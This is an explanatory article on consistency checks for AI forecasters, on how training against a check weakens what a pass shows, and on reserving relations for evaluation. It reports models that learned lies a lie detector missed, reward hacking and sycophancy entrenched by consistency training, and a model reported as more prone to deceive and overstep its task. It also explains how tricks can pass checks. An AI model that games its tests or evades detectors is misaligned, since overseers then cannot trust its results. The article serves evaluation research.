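# Training on Some Consistency Checks and Evaluating on Others

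## What is a consistency check, and what does passing one show?

A consistency check tests an AI model by asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers fit together, so the evaluator does not need to know the right answers. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it will not, the evaluator can tell before the vote that at least one of the numbers is wrong. Software engineers have tested programs in a similar way since the late 1990s and call it metamorphic testing. Much of the recent work is on language models that forecast events, because forecasts have to obey the laws of probability.

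Developers can also use such checks to improve a model, by training it until its answers agree. If it then scores well, it may have a better picture of the world, or it may just have learned how to pass the checks. One way to tell these apart is to train on some kinds of check and evaluate on others. How well that works depends first on what passing a check shows about a model that wasn't trained to pass it.

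### Evaluation without an answer key

Most tests of AI models compare the output with an answer key. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) considered the case where nobody can write a key because the model is better at the task than the people judging it. This is already true of chess engines. Spectators can see who won, but even strong players cannot reliably say whether a given move by a top engine was a mistake.

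Other tasks lack an answer key for more ordinary reasons. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody will learn whether the defendant would have reoffended on release. A forecast about 2028 has a right answer, but nobody will know it until then. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wrote 3,000 sets of linked questions that resolve by 2028, so that evaluators can compare forecasters now.

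Even without an answer key, people often know how several answers must relate when they cannot judge any one of them. Fluri and his co-authors gave the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Whether or not that number is right, the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

### Relations, check items and violation scores

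Formally, a check joins a condition R on questions to a condition S on answers. For example, R might be that one question is the negation of the other, and S that the two probabilities sum to one. The check relies on the rule that whenever the questions satisfy R, correct answers satisfy S. This rule is called the relation. A check item is one specific set of questions to which the relation applies, such as "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail to pass?". One relation can produce any number of check items, so a negation item that is new to a model may differ only in subject from thousands it was trained on.

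People must be able to verify R themselves, which is why the method can apply to tasks where the model outperforms them. For example, a beginner who cannot judge a chess position can still see that two boards are mirror images.

Real forecasts are never perfectly coherent, so evaluators need a violation score to measure how far the answers depart from the relation. The score is zero exactly when S holds. Paleka and colleagues derived theirs from betting, treating the model's probabilities as prices in a market. If the prices violate the relation, a trader can profit by correcting them, and the violation score V is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever happens. A trader who moves the price of a statement from q to p earns log p − log q if the statement turns out true.

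Suppose a model gives an event x a probability of 0.5 and gives "not x" a probability of 0.6. The second answer implies a probability of 0.4 for x, so the model has quoted two prices for the same thing. The trader moves both markets to a single estimate: p for x and 1 − p for not x. If x happens, the trader earns log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4). If x does not happen, the trader earns log((1 − p)/0.5) + log((1 − p)/0.6). The guaranteed profit is the smaller of these two amounts, and it is largest where they are equal, at p ≈ 0.45. Both amounts are then about 0.01. Solving the same equation for any pair of forecasts, with F(x) for the probability that the model gives to x, yields

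V = −2 log( √(F(x)(1 − F(not x))) + √((1 − F(x)) F(not x)) ).

The paper uses this case as its threshold, so an item fails when V reaches 0.01. The pair (0.5, 0.51) scores only about 0.0001 and passes. The same error scores higher when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.1, but they score about 0.057, more than five times as much as the pair (0.5, 0.6). The paper also uses a frequentist score alongside this arbitrage score. It measures how many standard deviations separate the answers from those of an imagined forecaster who runs a simulation of the world a fixed number of times and reports how often each event occurred.

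### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A failed check item proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it does not show which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so the numbers cannot both be right. Both are wrong if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but only the second is wrong if they are 40% and 30%.

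When a chess engine plays the move it rates best, its estimate of the position should hardly change, since the estimate already assumes best play. Fluri and colleagues found a position from a master-level game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of superhuman strength, gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, the engine put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force mate. The contradiction between the two estimates revealed the error without a stronger player having to judge the move.

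The proof holds only if the questions satisfy R. Language models now write many check items, and they make mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had a second model screen their items, then read 50 of the approved items for each kind of relation themselves. They found no faulty items, but the error rate for each kind could still be up to about 6%. A failure may also reflect unstable answers more than contradictory beliefs. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models some items in three different wordings. Two of the models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were equally inconsistent on average. GLM's inconsistencies mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's stayed around nonzero values, so asking again would not help.

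In a system built from several models, the models can contradict each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists forecasts in which a different language model supplied the probability of each outcome. For the party of New York's next governor, the three probabilities were 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24, which add up to about 1.33. The total exceeds 1, so at least one probability is wrong, though each model might give coherent probabilities if asked about all three outcomes.

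Passing a check proves less than failing one, because it rules out only errors that would have broken the tested relation on the tested questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd but coherent, so no check based on the laws of probability will catch it.

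What a pass shows also depends on which questions were asked. In a sample of 400,000 positions, Leela's estimate shifted by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, after 0.03% of its own recommended moves. An evaluator who drew a few hundred positions at random would probably have seen no shift of that size. Fluri and colleagues tested a different relation, that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns leaves its value unchanged. They found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that bred positions to maximize the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar show that, with a fixed set of answers, adding questions can raise their measure of incoherence but never lower it. They also found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. To establish that a model is consistent, an evaluator would have to cover every set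 of related questions, which is infeasible for most relations.

### Ten relations and their link to accuracy

A pass can still be evidence if models that pass tend to be right more often than models that fail. Paleka and colleagues measured this for ten relations between forecasts. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, and ran several both with and without written-out reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had generated from news articles. All the questions resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers combined them into linked sets and put each question to the model separately, so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

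They then compared each forecaster's average violation score with its Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The table lists the ten relations and their correlations for the arbitrage score. A, B and C are events, and F is the stated probability.

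| Relation | Questions | What the answers must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, which means the same | F(A) = F(B) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | A; B, which follows from A | F(A) ≤ F(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
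| And | A; B; A and B | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | A; B; A or B | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | A; B but not A; A or B | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
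| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(all three) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The relations differ greatly in how closely they track accuracy. Consistency on conditional probabilities (Cond) correlates strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Consistency on the Or relation has almost no correlation with accuracy on the platform questions, and on the news questions the forecasters that were more consistent on negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Averaged over all ten relations, the correlation is 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions.

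Each correlation rests on only a dozen or so forecasters, because those with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, were excluded. With so few points, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 is hard to distinguish from none, so the negative value for negation may be noise. The correlations also depend on the choice of score. On the platform questions, the correlation for ExpEvidence rises from 0.20 to 0.77 under the frequentist score, and the average over all ten checks rises to 0.85.

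The paper raises a more serious doubt, which is that better models are both more coherent and more accurate, and this alone would produce part of the correlation. For comparison, it reports that the models' error rates on the college questions of MMLU, a general exam that has nothing to do with forecasting, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the averaged arbitrage score. Much of what the checks detected may therefore have been general ability.

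Some relations are also easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. By the conditions in the table, the same forecaster also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or. This is a simple case of a shared shortcut, a single behaviour that satisfies several relations without the understanding they are meant to reveal. The forecaster fails only the But, Cond and CondCond checks, which have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. Ten relations are too few to establish a general rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if a pass is more informative when it is harder to get by accident.

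Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, adjust their scores for chance. They work out how often random truth values would satisfy a constraint. "A or B" holds in three of the four possible combinations and "A and B" in only one, so satisfying the first 75% of the time is no better than chance. Their score runs from 0 for the chance rate to 1 for perfect satisfaction. Pre-trained language models scored poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency.

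### Newer measurements

The link between coherence and accuracy has held up in later models. Andrews and Sarkar had fifteen models forecast the next day's return of a stock, with questions covering every event that could be described using four ranges of return. They measured incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. (This measure has different units from V, and the pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.05 here.) The models ranked in nearly the same order by coherence as by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a large lead in coherence went with a small lead in accuracy. This is again a comparison between models, so general ability could account for the link.

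Potash avoids that difficulty by comparing items within a single model. Each item contains a short record, such as a news source's past reports and how many proved true. In separate calls, the model estimates four probabilities: that a claim is true, that the source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that the claim is true if the source is careless. The last three imply a value for the first, by the same law that underlies ExpEvidence. In all seven models, items with a larger gap between the direct estimate and the implied value tended to have larger errors against the known truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Differences in ability between models cannot explain these correlations. Potash points out that they are partly arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be near the truth. Harder items may also increase both the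 gap and the error.

A model can also become less consistent on some checks as its forecasts become more accurate. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on the outcomes of about 50,000 questions drawn from news stories, without rewarding consistency. Its forecasts became more accurate, and its average arbitrage score on the ten relations fell by about 15%. (The paper's main text gives 44%, but its table does not support that figure.) Violations of the "And" relation fell by three quarters, but violations of the negation relation rose by 46%. An evaluator who checked only negation would have concluded that the training had done harm.

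In other settings nearly every model passes, so we learn little about a model from a pass. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports how often models' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes summed to one, within a small tolerance. All 21 entries scored between 0.993 and 0.996. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest but had the worst Brier score of any model in the study, 0.303. In the study's worked examples, a model gives its probabilities for all three outcomes of a football match in one answer, so it can make them sum to one without any insight into football.

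The result is quite different when the model answers each question without seeing its other answers. Even capable forecasters can then break basic rules of probability. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search the web, related questions separately. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have summed to one, but the root-mean-square error was roughly 0.2. For sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, the typical error was close to 0.5.

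None of these studies had optimized its forecasters on the checks before taking the measurements above, so any coherence the models had was a by-product of other training. Paleka and colleagues warn against assuming that the correlations with accuracy also hold for models trained for consistency. When they adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular relations, the adjustments improved consistency on those relations but did not reliably improve accuracy.

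## How does training on a check change what a pass is worth?

A pass counts as evidence only if models with the wanted property pass more often than models without it. Training on a check changes how often each kind of model passes. It can also change how many models have the property. One of these changes may make a passing model more likely to have the property while the other makes it less likely.

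### The odds after a pass

Call a model sound if it has the property the evaluator cares about, such as an accurate picture of the world, and unsound if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

odds of soundness after a pass = [P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)] × [P(sound) / P(unsound)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often sound models pass than unsound ones. The second bracket is the base rate written as odds. A base rate of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3.

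Both brackets depend on the training method, so the correlations Paleka and colleagues found between consistency and accuracy may not hold for forecasters trained on the checks.

Suppose a developer trains 200 models without using the check, and 100 of them turn out sound. If 90 of the sound models and 30 of the unsound ones pass, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a pass raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 75% (90 of 120). Now suppose the developer adds the check to the training, and again 100 of the 200 models are sound, but 99 of the sound models and 95 of the unsound ones pass. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.04, and a pass raises the probability of soundness only from 50% to 51% (99 of 194).

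Unsound models could catch up by learning tricks that pass the check. To pass the negation check, a forecaster can work out what probability it would have given the original event and subtract that from one, or it can answer 50% to every question. Training that rewards only consistency between answers will reward both tricks.

So far we have assumed that the base rate, the share of models that are sound, stays at 50%. If training on the check also raises the base rate, a passing model may be as trustworthy as before. With a likelihood ratio of 1.04, returning to odds of 3 requires base-rate odds of about 2.88, or a base rate of about 74%. Above 74%, a model that passes after training on the check is more likely to be sound than one that passed without that training.

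But a developer can no longer use the check to tell whether the base rate has risen that far. Of the trained models, 97% pass if the base rate is 50%, and 98% pass if it is 74%. The developer therefore needs other evidence about how many of the models are sound.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is a forum post on whether developers should train models on detectors of misbehaviour. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) It quotes a 2022 remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". The better thoughts raise the base rate in the formula, and the hidden ones lower the likelihood ratio. In that remark, he doesn't say which effect is larger.

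### Discarding the models that fail

In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that a developer can preserve the value of a pass by keeping the test out of training and using it only to reject finished models. His example is a test for misalignment (goals or behaviour the developer did not intend), but the arithmetic applies to any test.

A developer has a long list of training ideas, of which 10% produce a sound model. Of sound models, 90% pass the test, and of unsound models, 90% fail it. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it at the end. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and picks again. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the base-rate odds are 1/9, so the odds after a pass are 1, meaning that half of the models that pass are sound. Since 18% of models pass (9% that are sound and 9% that are not), the developer needs about 5.6 training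 runs for each pass.

Alternatively, the developer could add the test to the loss, the quantity that gradient descent reduces by adjusting the model's weights step by step. MacDermott supposes that a tiny change to the weights is enough to make an unsound model pass the test without making it sound. Gradient descent would then probably make that change and leave the model unsound. Nearly every model would pass, so the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1, and the chance that a passing model is sound would be the base rate of 10%.

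The 50% figure can be proved from Bayes' rule, provided the draws are random and independent and the test has no influence on training. The 10% figure is MacDermott's judgement about how gradient descent would behave. He acknowledges that this is not quite a mathematical question, because the answer depends on the path that training takes.

His analogy for the difference is a person who wants to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. If she stops strangers and asks them on the spot, the first to succeed will very likely speak French. If she first puts up a poster advertising the phrase and the prize, anyone can look up the translation, and the winner is no more likely to speak French than the next passer-by. The phrase is equally hard in both cases, but the poster lets people prepare for it.

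### When training on the test can be the better choice

A published reply to MacDermott uses the same formula to dispute the general conclusion. The developer cares about the product of the two brackets, so training on a test is worthwhile if it raises the base rate by more than it weakens the test. In MacDermott's example, training that makes a pass completely uninformative still benefits the developer if it raises the share of sound models from 10% to more than 50%. If the likelihood ratio falls only from 9 to 3, a base rate above 25% is enough.

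The reply's main explanation for how a test that is easy to cheat could still make models sound is timing. Early in training, a model may not be capable of cheating, so the easiest way for it to pass is to behave as intended. If that behaviour persists as the model grows more capable, the finished model is sound, even though an unsound model of the same ability would also have passed. The reply also denies that the closeness of passing and failing models determines what gradient descent will do, because the rest of the loss matters too. If the rest of the loss is already much lower for unsound models that fail the test than for unsound models that pass, a small reward for passing may change very little.

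Training on a badly chosen test can also lower the base rate. The reply's example is a test that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly sound model with some small flaws would lose points by admitting them, while a dishonest one would keep quiet. A consistency check could go wrong similarly, since a forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the negation relation perfectly, while a knowledgeable one with slightly noisy answers does not. If training pushes models towards always answering 50%, sound models may pass less often than unsound ones, in which case the likelihood ratio is below 1 and a pass is evidence that the model is unsound.

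Experiments with lie detectors show that training on a test can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the test. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a detector to recognize lies from a language model's internal activity. They used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on the labels. Their simulated labellers chose a lie over the truth 73% of the time if the detector missed the lie, but only 5% if the detector caught it. Training therefore tended to reward lies that the detector missed.

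When the model was trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, how often it lied depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The honest model's answers got detector scores similar to those of truthful answers in the dataset, while almost all of the deceptive model's answers scored below the alarm threshold. An evaluator who knew only that the detector had raised no alarm could have been looking at either model.

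Two other training choices also affected how often the model lied. When it learned from the fixed pairs of answers without trying out its own, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that it had too little opportunity to discover which lies would get through. The other choice was how strongly to penalize the model for drifting away from its original version. With a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying towards zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. MacDermott's guess about gradient descent therefore holds under some training conditions and fails under others. But the experiments used a single dataset and started from models that their developers had already trained to be honest, so they don't establish when the guess would hold for larger models.

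There is more direct evidence on how consistency training affects the base rate. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, began with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and deliberately trained each one to misbehave in a particular way. They then applied seven methods of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again. The effect depended on the kind of fault:

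| Fault | What the model does | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaves broadly after training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | Relies on a misleading pattern in the training data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with users who are wrong | 25% |

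One of the methods trains a model so that its internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue matches its activity on the same prompt without the cue. On average, it cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. The researchers say sycophancy rose because these models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so the training copied that fault to prompts with the cue. More generally, they argue that consistency training tends to remove unstable faults and reinforce stable ones. A forecaster with a coherent but mistaken view of the world would have a stable fault.

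Agreement was not the only cause of the improvements. As a comparison, Africa and Mani trained models on single answers the models had generated, without scoring or selecting those answers for consistency. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Fewer faults after consistency training are therefore not enough to show that the consistency requirement was responsible. The study measured how often models misbehaved, which bears on the base rate. It did not measure how well a consistency check separates good models from bad ones after training, so it gives no estimate of the likelihood ratio.

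### Correlated ideas and limited budgets

MacDermott's 50% depends on each training idea having its own independent chance of working. In practice, most of the ideas come from the same people, or from people who read each other's work, so they may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it is still 50% likely to be sound. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the probability that the second is sound is back at 10%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the probability is only about 1.2%. A developer who keeps trying ideas will eventually get a pass, but the passing model will be sound only 10% of the time, the same as if there had been no test.

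Real cases lie between full independence and this extreme. Discarding failed models helps when some ideas work and others don't, but it helps less when the test is poor or sound models are very rare. As MacDermott grants, with a base rate of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 2, a passing model has only a 2% chance of being sound.

Cost is another obstacle, because few developers could afford to throw away several large training runs. With his original numbers and independent ideas, a developer who can pay for three runs has a 55% chance that none of the three models passes. If the developer would release a failed model in that case, the overall chance that the released model is sound is about 23%. If the developer can pay for only one run and will release the result regardless, the chance is 10%, and the test makes no difference. Such a developer has more to gain from raising the base rate, even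 if that spoils the test, while a developer who is willing to release nothing gains more from keeping the test informative.

Companies sometimes refuse to release a model that fails. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment work at several stages of that model's training and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Later that month, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what a task allowed.

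OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* introduced two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the more efficient GPT-6.2 Sol. How much a pass by such a successor is worth depends on how the developer used the tests that earlier models failed. If it made a fresh attempt without aiming at those tests, the situation resembles MacDermott's redraw. If it used them to train the faults away, the likelihood ratio may have fallen, and a good score would need support from tests that played no part in the repair. In an intermediate case, the developer leaves the tests out of training but uses their results to decide what to try next, so the attempts are no longer random draws.

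Choosing the model with the highest score is also different from accepting the first one that passes. Africa and Mani prove that picking the best-scoring output from a larger number of one model's random outputs makes misbehaviour less likely if higher scores go with less misbehaviour across the whole range, and more likely if they go with more. The same reasoning applies to picking among finished models. A score that is a good guide in the middle of the range may be a bad one at the top, where an exceptional result can come from either an exceptionally good model or an exceptionally large measurement error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on how measures tend to break down when people optimize for them, describes how selecting for ever higher scores brings less and less improvement when very large errors are more common than very large differences in real quality. When very large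 errors are more common still, it makes the expected quality worse. A developer who fixes a passing mark in advance and accepts the first model to reach it avoids most of this risk.

### What a failure still shows

A failure can remain strong evidence of unsoundness after training has made a pass nearly uninformative. In the invented example with 200 models, 10 sound models and 70 unsound ones fail before training on the check, so a failure lowers the probability of soundness from 50% to 12.5%. After training, 1 sound model and 5 unsound ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability to about 17% and is almost as informative as before. But failures drop from 40% of results to 3%, so the evaluator will seldom see one.

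After training, whether a failure helps tell sound models from unsound ones depends on which models still fail. If 2% of sound models and 2% of unsound ones still failed, a failure would not help tell them apart. It would still prove that the model had given a wrong answer somewhere in that item, as it does for a model not trained on the check. It would also show that the model had not fully learned the relation it was trained on. Perhaps it had learned to give matching answers only for the kinds of question it saw in training.

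The exact score may still be useful after the pass-or-fail verdict no longer is. Cundy and Gleave found this in the model that lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of its lies scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also caused more false alarms. An evaluator could try the same with a violation score, failing models for smaller departures from the relation than before.

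The new threshold may not suit a model trained in another way. The model trained on fixed pairs of answers also had raised detector scores, although 85% of its answers were true, so a lower threshold would have flagged many truthful answers. To interpret a failure at the stricter threshold, an evaluator would need some answers from the trained model that are already known to be true or false.

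## When is a reserved relation really separate, and how is transfer measured?

A developer can train a model on some relations, called trained relations, and keep others, called reserved relations, out of all optimization and use them only for evaluation. Transfer occurs when optimizing a trained relation also improves the answers on a reserved one. A pass on a reserved relation shows more when that relation differs more from the trained ones, because two relations can have different names and formulas and still test almost the same thing.

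### Five degrees of separation

Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on the negation relation, using questions about elections. Here are five ways to evaluate it afterwards, from the least separate to the most:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | Negation questions about elections that the model did not see in training |
| Wording | Negation questions in an unfamiliar format |
| Relation | Whether "A or B" gets at least as high a probability as A |
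| Family of relations | Whether conditional probabilities fit with unconditional ones |
| Domain | Whether the model's choices fit together when it spends a budget |

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that apply a set of rules to a scenario. A model is consistent if its verdict on the whole set agrees with its verdicts on the rules one at a time. In preliminary experiments, models fine-tuned on consistent examples generalized poorly to scenarios outside the training data.

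New items can also differ from the training items to varying degrees. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained models on instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. Models scored lower when the numbers in the training instructions came from a different range than those in the test, but training on a wider range removed this disadvantage. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models to give the same answer to differently formatted prompts and held out some formats for evaluation. Agreement on the unseen formats generally rose with the number of formats in training.

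*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) gives the most systematic comparison of these degrees. It uses suites of small tests for BERT, a language model from 2018. Each test belongs to a functionality, such as "negating a positive statement makes it negative", and each functionality belongs to a class, such as negation. A functionality corresponds roughly to a relation, and a class to a family of relations. Some tests are consistency checks, which require the same answer after a harmless change, but most have a known right answer.

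The researchers trained models on part of each suite and evaluated them on the rest. The table gives results for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests. The score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the tests and accuracy on ordinary data, out of 100.

| Task | No training on tests | New cases | New functionality | New class | New test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
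| Judging sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Scores fall with each step away from the training data. In reading comprehension, testing only on new cases would have shown a gain of 22 points, but on new classes the trained model scored 4 points lower than a model that had never trained on the tests.

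But the ranking is only a rough guide to how hard a reserved test will be, because a closer relation can make the test harder. Two of the functionalities concern swapped names. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are the same question, while "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained on one of these functionalities tended to apply its answer to the other, where it was wrong. The model did better on the reserved functionality when the researchers withheld the whole class, because it then could not learn the misleading pattern.

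### Relations that follow from other relations

One relation entails another if any forecaster who satisfies the first everywhere must also satisfy the second. Reserving a relation for evaluation gives little separation if a training relation entails it. Several of the ten relations that Paleka and colleagues defined entail one another, as their formulas show.

For any two events A and B, with F as the stated probability, the But relation requires

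F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A).

It must also hold when the first event is "A and B" and the second is B:

F((A and B) or B) = F(A and B) + F(B but not (A and B)).

The event "(A and B) or B" is just B, and "B but not (A and B)" is the same as "B but not A". The Paraphrase relation requires equal probabilities for questions that mean the same, so the second equation becomes

F(B) = F(A and B) + F(B but not A).

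Subtracting this from the first equation and rearranging gives

F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B),

which is the AndOr relation. A developer who trains on But and Paraphrase and reserves AndOr has therefore reserved something that already follows from the training.

Negation follows almost as easily. If B is "not A", the But relation becomes F(A or not A) = F(A) + F(not A). The event "A or not A" is certain, so a forecaster who gives certain events a probability of 1 satisfies Negation. Consequence, And, and Or also follow, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. For example, if A implies B, then "A or B" is the same as B, so F(B) equals F(A) plus another probability, which cannot be negative.

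Cond, the relation for conditional probabilities, does not follow from the relations between unconditional events. Suppose a forecaster gives rain on Saturday 50%, rain on Sunday 50% and rain on both days 40%. It also gives 10% to rain on Sunday only and 60% to rain on at least one day. These numbers satisfy the But relation and every other relation between unconditional events. If the forecaster ignores the condition when asked for the probability of rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday, it will answer 50%, but Cond requires 80%, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

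If certain events are given a probability of 1, adding Cond to But and Paraphrase is enough to derive the other seven relations. CondCond is Cond applied twice, first to A and B and then to "A and B" and C. For ExpEvidence, Cond turns the two products on the right-hand side into the probabilities of "A and B" and "A but not B", which add up to F(A).

A common way to reserve a relation is to train on all the others. With these ten relations, the reserved one always follows logically from the other nine, provided that events that are certain get a probability of 1 and impossible events get 0. Consequence entails Paraphrase, because two events with the same meaning imply each other. AndOr and Paraphrase entail But. CondCond and Paraphrase entail Cond when the third event in CondCond is certain. The remaining seven relations follow from But, Paraphrase and Cond.

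This reasoning assumes that the model satisfies the trained relations exactly and on every question used in the derivation, but real models do neither. The derivation of AndOr uses But twice and Paraphrase twice, so if each use can be off by 0.05, AndOr can be off by 0.20. The training data may also lack the kind of item the derivation needs. Paleka and colleagues build their But items by pairing ordinary forecasting questions, so the first event would not normally be a compound such as "A and B". A pass on AndOr after training on But and Paraphrase is still informative, but it mainly shows that the training carried over to new items.

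In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) describes a check that leaves even fewer relations to reserve for evaluation. It uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities comes from a single probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. As in the study by Andrews and Sarkar, the score is the largest guaranteed profit, computed by linear programming, a standard optimization method. If that profit is zero, the answers satisfy every relation that the laws of probability impose on them. Andrews suggests using the profit as a training penalty as well as a score. If such training drove it to zero on a set of answers, those answers would pass any further coherence test.

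The evaluator would have to ask about other events or test something other than probabilities of events. Andrews's check does not cover conditional questions. He also describes an equivalent check for spending choices. If a model buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, it should not buy the second basket at prices that make the first one cheaper. He treats choices between uncertain payoffs as a third kind of test. A model could pass the first two checks and still fail to combine its beliefs and preferences when making these choices.

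Spending choices are further from negation than AndOr is, but they may leave little room for improvement. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on a standard index of consistent spending, in tests with only two goods and few budgets. An evaluator who used those tests as the reserved relation could hardly have observed any transfer, whatever the training had done.

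### Shortcuts that satisfy several relations

Two relations can be logically independent and still have a shortcut in common. The forecaster who always answers 50% passes seven of the ten relations, as the formulas confirm:

| Relation | With every answer at 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| AndOr | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | Pass |
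| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| But | 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5 | Fail |
| Cond | 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5 | Fail |
| CondCond | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5 | Fail |
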